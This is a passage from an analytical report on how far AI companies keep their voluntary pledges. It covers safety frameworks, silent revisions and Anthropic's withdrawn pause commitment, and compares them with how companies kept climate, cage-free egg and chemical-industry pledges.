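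| Report water and electricity use | Whether the reports appear, and utility records | What counts as the site's own use |
| Use less power when demand is especially high | Grid data, where available | How large a cut, and how often |
| Publish a local compact and name a contact for residents | Whether both exist | The terms, which vary by site |

News reports differed on the secrecy promise. Deutscher wrote that OpenAI had pledged not to use non-disclosure agreements, while Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*, wrote that it would limit them. Gil's description is closer to the terms. A company negotiating a power price or a land purchase could call most of what residents want to know competitively sensitive.

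The compact may also cover fewer places than readers expect. Its promises on costs and on giving residents a say apply to future data centres that OpenAI "owns and operates", but OpenAI often rents. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Protesters in Saline, Michigan, have been fighting a data centre that another developer is building for Oracle and OpenAI. The January pledge covered Stargate sites as a group, and OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) listed Michigan among the states where it had sites under development. If OpenAI treated the compact as replacing the January pledge, it would weaken its promise on prices.

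OpenAI hasn't relied on that limit in Ohio. It has promised an annual public report there on hiring, community investment, water and energy, and says it will work with residents on an Ohio Community Compact. Local officials are also seeking firmer terms. Under a proposed agreement that Pike County (2026) opened for public comment on 18 November, the developer's side would pay $1.5 billion in return for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. Of this, $120 million would be due even if no building was running. The remaining $1.38 billion assumes 17 buildings and would fall if the company built fewer. Once signed, the agreement would be a contract, so the county would not have to rely on OpenAI's goodwill to get the money.

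In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, OpenAI says that its project in the Georgia county will not raise residents' rates, and that state utility rules forbid passing its costs on to existing customers. Those rules make the promise more believable, but they also mean that the law already requires part of it. OpenAI says it has committed $80 million to the county beyond its taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students, or about $343 each.

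The compact was one month old in early December 2026 and had not yet faced an expensive test, such as a cancelled project that leaves a utility with a power line nobody needs. It may be easier to keep because Google and Anthropic have made similar promises about electricity costs. OpenAI has also asked lawmakers to require developers to pay those costs and to limit their use of non-disclosure agreements. If lawmakers agree, OpenAI's rivals would have to bear the same costs.

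### Why some of these promises were easier to keep

A one-off act protects people best when the company can't undo it alone. OpenAI could keep most of its promise to former employees by sending them a letter releasing them. Silencing them again would have required their agreement, and each of them had written evidence of the release. Meta's deletion of its face templates was also a one-off act, but Meta could largely reverse it by itself.

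Character.AI and xAI have to keep enforcing their restrictions against users who are trying to get past them. Some failures are inevitable, so a few children on Character.AI would not prove bad faith. Whether these promises have been kept is therefore a matter of degree, and neither company promised a maximum error rate that outsiders could hold it to. Grok's failures in January were far too frequent to excuse as inevitable, since the chatbot complied with most of the requests reporters made.

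To keep DeepMind's promise, every future manager at Google had to leave the arrangement alone, though nobody had to build a filter. The arrangement lasted about three years. British regulators had investigated the project but had not written Suleyman's promise into an order, so the promise gave them no separate ground to stop the transfer. The hospitals' contracts did give each trust a right to refuse.

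The attorneys general wrote down what OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control meant in practice, including who appoints directors and who can halt a release. OpenAI can't quietly edit those terms the way it edited its usage policy in 2024. But the attorneys general had unusual leverage, because OpenAI needed them not to object to a deal worth billions to it. A town has much less leverage once it has approved a data centre, so Pike County has good reason to settle the terms before it signs.

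## Are published safety commitments kept, and are readers told when they weaken?

The two attorneys general who recorded OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control can object if the company departs from it. Nobody has that power over most commitments about model safety, which developers write themselves, publish on their own websites and can revise when they like.

Unlike backlash pledges, few of these commitments were made in response to a scandal. Some came out of meetings with governments, which companies had reason to satisfy if they wanted to avoid stricter rules, and others were one company's own idea. Without a protest to draw attention to a commitment, few people outside the field know what the company promised, so it can weaken the commitment without disappointing many of them. But the documents are long and detailed, and anyone who keeps the old versions can compare them with the new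 ones line by line.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report on what their models could do, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. All of them intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

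At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Under the main rules in these documents, if a model reaches a threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it or, in the strictest versions, stop training. Anthropic had published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other developers followed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul but seem not to have kept the promise, since two years later the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging each of them to publish a full framework.

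### Did the companies do what they told the White House?

Wang and colleagues calculated an average score of 53 percent for the White House commitments, but scores varied widely between companies. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent, and Apple satisfied four, or 13 percent. Each indicator was a phrase taken word for word from the commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also report 22.9 percent for this commitment, but that figure is too high to be consistent with their other results. Three indicators concerned weights, so the 16 companies could score at most 48 points in total. Eleven scored zero and the other five scored at most two points each, so the total could not exceed ten points, or 21 percent.

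The scores are based on what companies published about themselves, so they measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so Apple may have scored 13 percent because it is secretive rather than careless.

High scores can also mislead, because a company earns the same points for a good description of its testing programme whether or not it gives its testers enough time. OpenAI earned every available point for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) reports that a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed through internal tests of its GPT-4o model in a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

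The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. They may be more careful, but most are also large companies with staff to write such documents, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. The scores also don't show how much the promises changed what companies did. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but each would probably have reported this anyway to attract customers.

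Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, examined the companies' conduct more closely for Transformer's article and thought that most were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. That would keep the promise under a narrow reading. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a test the commitments named. Meta replied that it tested for a related ability, autonomous hacking.

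### Election promises and report cards

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and online platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-generated election content. They promised to tell the public what they were doing, a promise the White House commitments did not include, so a company that reported nothing broke at least that part of the accord.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviews what the companies said on three occasions in the year after the pledge. About 23 of the 27 gave some information to Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center, a think tank. The companies may have got tired of answering, but they also had more to fear from a senator.

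On average, the companies' replies covered about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments, and many answers were too vague to check. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what those teams did. Google, by contrast, cited a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The Brennan Center accepted every statement as true, so its ratings may overstate what the companies did. They may also be unfair to a company that did the work but didn't report it.

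The AI Safety Index is meant to assess companies' practices as a whole, using 37 indicators. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. These grades don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic had also received a C+ the previous winter, even though it withdrew the best-known commitment in its safety framework between the two editions.

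In its index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Readers wary of the institute's advocacy can check this finding against the companies' published frameworks.

### How much do companies leave out when they revise?

Few people will compare two versions of a 20-page policy, so most readers who want to know what changed will rely on the company's changelog or blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those readers would miss.

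Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from 12 developers, along with anything each company had published about its revisions. Seven had revised their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, recording whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved each commitment in the older version, and which commitments were new.

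A change counted as material if it altered one of six things:

- what the commitment covers;
- what triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly it binds, on a scale from "must" down to "may";
- what the company will disclose;
- what follows from a test result.

Zhu then classed a change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account did not identify it at all.

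Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that the company partially announced and S the number that were silent. The two rates are

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14, and did not announce the other ten. The unannounced share is therefore 24 percent (the lenient rate), or 57 percent if partially announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate).

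Across the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes, 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent) were silent by the strict measure and 118 (30 percent) by the lenient one. Under the strict measure, a company gets no credit for a changelog that reports "less prescriptive" safeguards, even though that tells readers where to look. But someone who relies on one particular safeguard still wouldn't know from the changelog whether it had been kept.

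These totals leave out the four xAI revisions because the company published no account of any of them. Those revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent. The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including those would lower the rate.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated one. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when those are included, the share falls to about 48 percent of all changes. These figures count every change equally, so Microsoft's decision to review its framework every 12 months instead of every six has the same weight as a developer's decision to drop a promise to stop training.

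Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, which counts a change as silent unless the company stated its direction, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were silent. The difference almost disappears on the lenient measure, which requires only a mention of the general subject, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings silent. Google DeepMind's most recent revision in the study is an extreme case. The company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

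A long explanation doesn't ensure that readers are told when commitments weaken. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, yet its strict rate was 67 percent. Google DeepMind had a better rate, 48 percent, with a 358-word changelog and six unannounced weakenings. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which goes further than the explanations California and the EU now require.

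Some edits came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a text that no longer covered models that match but don't surpass the most advanced ones. Two people who downloaded version 1.1 a month apart could have read different commitments.

The study's main weakness is that its coding relied on Claude models and one researcher. The models made the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputes alone. No other human coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced them, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55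 percent, against Zhu's 58 percent, so the overall picture seems fairly sound, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a changelog may be proud of the new parts and not think to list what they replaced. A high rate means readers weren't told, which is a problem for them whether or not anyone meant to hide the change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

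Anthropic's original framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to stop if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place in time. That was an unusually costly promise for a company to make, and Anthropic changed it in stages.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if safeguards were not ready | What readers were told |
|---|---|---|
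| 1.0, September 2023 | "Pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Original text |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with faster or simpler measures | The changelog did not identify the change |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Still "pause training" of certain models until ASL-3 security was in place | No new change to the pause reported |
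| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its rivals all have strong safeguards and it needs to match them | Anthropic explained the removal at length |

The October 2024 revision was the first departure, replacing a promise to stop with a promise to find another way to continue. Anthropic could argue that nothing important had changed, because the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the normal safeguards. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

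*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that the same revision widened an exception. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

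Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause on 24 February 2026, the day its chief executive met Hegseth about the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon was objecting to the usage policy, a separate document from the one that contained the pause, and a rewrite of this size presumably took much longer than the final days of that dispute, so the two events may be less connected than the timing suggests. The pressure Anthropic described came from other AI developers.

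Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. In its view, if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported.

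Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial might give a better answer, but stronger models had appeared by the time one finished. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to build some of the protections needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

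Anthropic promised more disclosure in place of the pause. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it decided to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on, though the company says these are "not hard commitments". If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had.

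Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. The original wording slightly supports his defence. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", which is less direct than "we will stop".

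But Anthropic's staff had apparently encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment people should hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI progress. A footnote about rivals does little to correct what employees tell people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the revision as a question of whether anyone could trust Anthropic's word.

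Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would find an excuse to break. They still saw a drawback. A pause would have been a believable signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have pushed governments or rivals to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

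Kaplan's argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. If other developers carried on, Anthropic would have given up its influence for little benefit. But if the pause shocked governments into acting, it could reduce the risk by far more than Anthropic's own contribution to it. No leading developer has tried pausing, so nobody knows which response is more likely.

Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors and so faced a collective action problem. It had since learned that its test results were unclear and that governments were moving slowly. These are better reasons to rewrite the thresholds and to lobby harder for regulation, which Williams and Freund recommend, than to give up the idea of stopping when a model is clearly dangerous.

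Anthropic weakened its unilateral pause commitment in October 2024 without identifying the change, then reversed it on 24 February 2026 and announced the reversal. The delays it still promises apply mainly when it is ahead or when its rivals are equally careful, which is when a delay would hurt it least. Anthropic never had to act on the original promise, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

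Anthropic announced the main change in version 3.0, but the rest of the revision was not easy to follow. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic clearly announced 28. Without announcing it, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its promises about security audits to another document. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up copies for the smaller revisions before and after this one, but not for version 3.0.

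### Looser wording at other developers

Other companies have made similar changes with less explanation.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Did the company's account identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold at which AI progress is "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Partly; it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
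| OpenAI | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | Evaluation by outsiders at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Meta | "Do not release" a model that reaches the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | Yes |
| xAI | Deploy only if a model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk, without that number | It published no account |

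Google DeepMind deleted the number from its definition but announced that it had sharpened the definition, which would lead readers to expect a more precise one. In the same revision, it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell which body was responsible.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied their safeguards to what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this as item 11 of its changelog. Under its third framework, Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors' models already pose.

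Clauses like these can lower standards across the industry even if each company moves only a little at a time. Suppose two developers take turns, each accepting 10 percent more risk than the other. After ten turns, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times the starting level. The argument for the clauses is that a fixed standard puts the careful company at a disadvantage and may not make anyone safer if its customers move to a careless rival.

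xAI's revisions are the easiest to judge. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify". It is hard to think of anything xAI could have learned in six months that would require the word "may".

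### Learning or weakening?

Developers do need to revise their safety frameworks, because they wrote them before anyone knew what the models would be able to do and because the frameworks are poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent.

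xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study. Stelling and colleagues could see that the wording had become weaker, but without a changelog and reasons they could not tell whether a company had learned something or just wanted more freedom. A company might also have simplified its public text while making its internal rules stricter.

Their comparison suggests that a revision is more likely to reflect learning if the company says what it found out and replaces the old rule with one that serves the same purpose. It looks more like weakening if the company removes a number, changes "will" to "may", or revises the rule shortly before it would have interfered with a release.

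In October 2024, for example, Anthropic allowed up to six rather than three months of improvements to a model between full assessments. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The change also saved Anthropic work, but its stated reason is specific, and outsiders can check whether later assessments became more thorough.

A change in May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. It argued that the relevant threat was many people bypassing a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing the change. But it activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

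Readers can judge whether a commitment has weakened only if the old text was specific enough to compare with the new. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" can accept more risk every year without changing the text, and the shift would not appear in a changelog or a study like Zhu's.

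## How often do companies in other industries keep pledges made under pressure?

Many AI safety commitments are too vague for anyone to work out how often companies keep them. Companies in other industries have made thousands of promises that name a date and a number, such as a percentage cut in emissions or a year by which a restaurant chain will stop buying eggs from caged hens. Researchers and campaigners have counted how many of those companies kept their promises.

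### Climate targets

The emissions targets that Jiang and colleagues studied are the best large sample of corporate promises that have reached their deadline, though most were not responses to a particular scandal. The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies about their climate impact. The researchers kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's own emissions or those from the energy it buys. On average, companies had promised to cut these by about 24 percent.

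| Outcome by 2021 | How the researchers defined it | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | The firm reported reaching its target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | The firm was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | The firm stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair, the Finnish airline, belongs to the last group. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its 2020 financial statements did not mention its climate target for that year. The company had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

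A firm that stops reporting on a target has not necessarily failed. Some firms replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, and the firms that stopped reporting cut emissions, as a group, about as much as those that met their targets. But where the researchers could calculate the result from disclosed emissions, firms would have missed 63 percent of the targets they stopped reporting on. If that rate held for all 320 firms that stopped reporting, misses would rise from 88 to about 290, or 28 percent of the sample. The pandemic explains little of the drop in reporting, since only 15 percent of these firms stopped in 2020.

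Even 28 percent may be too low for companies in general, because the firms reported their own progress and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that answer CDP's survey.

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed a target, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss. FedEx and Kraft Heinz both acknowledged theirs and got headlines about it. Their shares then did 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over about two weeks, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines hurt the shares, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish firms that admit failure more than firms that hide it.

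In countries that required environmental disclosure, a smaller share of firms met their targets than in other countries, because more targets disappeared. The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it.

*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) found that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of those targets were at risk.

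### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups won most pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens by campaigning against particular companies, so these pledges are closer to the ones AI companies make under public backlash. Nearly every major American restaurant chain, food retailer and food manufacturer made such a pledge between 2014 and 2016, according to Truthout's *Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability*. More than 400 companies set deadlines of 2026 or earlier.

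The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run such campaigns, tracks the results worldwide. In *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, Sarfas reports that by 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 percent in the previous year's report. For pledges due by 2022, Open Wing Alliance (2023) found that companies had fulfilled 89 percent, were late but reporting progress on 4 percent, and were not reporting publicly on 7 percent. That 7 percent is far below the 31 percent of companies that had gone silent in the climate study.

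These figures probably overstate somewhat how well companies keep their pledges. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that the rate counts companies rather than hens or eggs. Suppose nine hotels that each buy a million eggs a year keep their pledges, and a supermarket chain that buys 91 million does not. The fulfilment rate would be 90 percent, but only 9 percent of the eggs would be cage-free.

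The rate also leaves out pledges that are not yet due. By 2023 campaigners had secured nearly 2,500 pledges, and 1,157 companies had finished the change. The companies that chose early deadlines may have been the ones that found the change easiest.

Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains that advocacy groups compile these reports themselves. The groups have an interest in showing donors that campaigns work, but they also need to find the companies that aren't keeping their pledges so they can campaign against them.

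Changes on American farms support the general picture. About 48 percent of the country's laying hens now live outside cages, up from 10 percent a decade ago, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). But 11 states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, so the pledges aren't the only cause of the change.

Campaigners keep pressing companies after they make a promise. The alliance publishes an annual ranking that sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs" (Open Wing Alliance, 2025). Radisson, the hotel group, promised in 2019 to go cage-free by 2025, then reported little progress and removed the deadline. Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments* reported that this put Radisson among the Bad Eggs. Campaigners noticed the missing deadline, whereas the climate targets that disappeared got no press coverage.

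Campaigners also reward companies for being open. In a discussion of *Cage-free in the US*, one campaigner said that a settlement sometimes requires the campaign to take down its public materials and the company to publish its progress. This eases the pressure on the company before it has fulfilled its pledge, but also gives campaigners the figures they would need to restart the campaign.

Some companies fulfill their pledges after the deadline. According to a comment on *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, the cumulative fulfillment rate for 2023 rose from 89 percent at the report's publication to 93 percent later. Follow-up campaigns may explain the rise, but farmers also need time to rebuild their barns, so some companies would have finished late without any reminder. The other evidence for follow-up is mostly campaigners' own experience. When a company says the change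 is impossible, campaigners can at least point to Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey, which The Humane League (2026) lists among the manufacturers that have reached 100 percent.

### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a plant had to cut. Members assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it. By 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

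King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database to which plants must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals, to get a total E. They then estimated E\*, the total one would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. A plant's relative emissions were

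RE = E − E\*,

so a positive number meant that the plant was dirtier than its peers.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have truthfully advertised large reductions that the programme did not cause. Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the association's good reputation.

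However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership reduced accidents. Because companies choose whether to join, the study based its comparison on regulatory pressure over pollution, which affected a firm's decision to join but should not have affected accidents at its plants. The two findings are compatible because members had a stronger shared reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while slightly higher emissions mostly go unnoticed.

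King and Lenox thought outside checks and penalties might make the programme work, and the association added checks. An industry representative told Duke's student newspaper (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced third-party verification for a new security programme. Third-party certification later became mandatory for Responsible Care as a whole. But *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found that it had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010.

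A company can pass an audit of its system for managing pollution without polluting less. King has since argued that successful programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The American nuclear industry's safety body, which was backed by the threat of regulation, twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

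Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. Outsiders may have rightly seen the other companies as safer, or the companies may have benefited from the promise before anyone knew whether they were keeping it.

### Boycotts and good publicity

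Research on boycotts explains why companies make concessions but offers little evidence of how long the concessions last. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts of large companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 targets, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a Kellogg School summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies conceded more often when a boycott got a lot of press, and press coverage had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference.

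A later study by King, using a different sample, found a lower rate. About a quarter of the 133 boycotts it covered won a concession, and the target's share price fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage (Kellogg School, *Boycotts and the bottom line*, 2011). By 2017 King was suggesting that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many campaigns were competing for attention (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research). But a company that resists at first may still change later. A 2011 shareholder resolution urging McDonald's to replace its foam cups failed, but the company began using paper cups in its US stores within two years (Kellogg Insight, *How Do Activists Create Change?*, 2015).

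Companies that don't concede can still improve their image. McDonnell and King paired each of 221 boycott targets with a similar company that faced no boycott, and counted both companies' press releases about good works in the six months before and after each boycott began. The targets' average rose from 2.4 to 3.4, while the other companies' average fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each extra newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent increase in the target's rate of such press releases. None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott.

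An AI company's announcement after a scandal is therefore weak evidence that the company has conceded to its critics, unless the announcement addresses their complaint, as Google's 2018 list did. A donation to a school, for example, would not have addressed the complaint against Google.

### What carries over to AI

The figures of 61 percent for climate targets and 92 percent for eggs are not good forecasts for AI pledges, because a company can finish switching to cage-free eggs or cutting its emissions by a set amount. Once its egg suppliers have replaced their cages, it has little reason to go back. A promise to stay out of weapons has no end point, so Google could have kept it for six years and still broken it in the seventh. Google's pledge has to be judged by how long the company kept it, while the egg figure shows how many companies completed a change.

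A cage-free pledge also has a deadline and a countable result, while a promise to develop AI safely often has neither. Some AI pledges are more specific. Character.AI set a deadline for closing open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI's data-centre compact promises figures on water and electricity. Safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care, since they mostly describe how a developer will manage risk and let it choose its own thresholds. The evidence from the chemical industry is a reason not to assume that a developer with a framework is safer than one without.

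That assumption would be hard to test for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because American law required both to report their emissions in the same way, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and decide which results to publish.

AI safety promises can also be harder to keep than food companies' promises. A food company can buy cage-free eggs from existing farms, and a rival that doesn't switch saves some money on eggs. An AI developer may have promised a safeguard that nobody has invented yet, and it may believe that a rival who goes ahead without one will gain a permanent lead. This is a reason to expect AI developers to keep their more demanding safety promises less often than food companies keep theirs.

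Some AI companies have dropped pledges silently, as other companies have dropped climate targets. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use and Google its weapons pledge without saying so, much as Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in its accounts. Jiang and colleagues found the missing climate targets by listing old promises and looking up each one, rather than waiting for news of a failure. Anyone could do the same for AI companies, and would also find the kept promises that journalists rarely report.

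Campaigners could also ask AI companies for promises that are easier to count. A developer might pledge to publish the results of its biological weapons tests for every new model within 30 days of release. Outsiders could then compare the number of models with the number of reports. But the developer could keep that pledge with weak tests, just as a chemical company could follow every code in Responsible Care without cutting its pollution any faster than other chemical companies.

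## Which features of a pledge predict that it will last?

Economists have explained why a company may stop wanting to keep a promise with no end point, and sociologists have explained how its staff can gradually stop following such a promise without anyone deciding to break it.

### Why a sincere promise can stop paying

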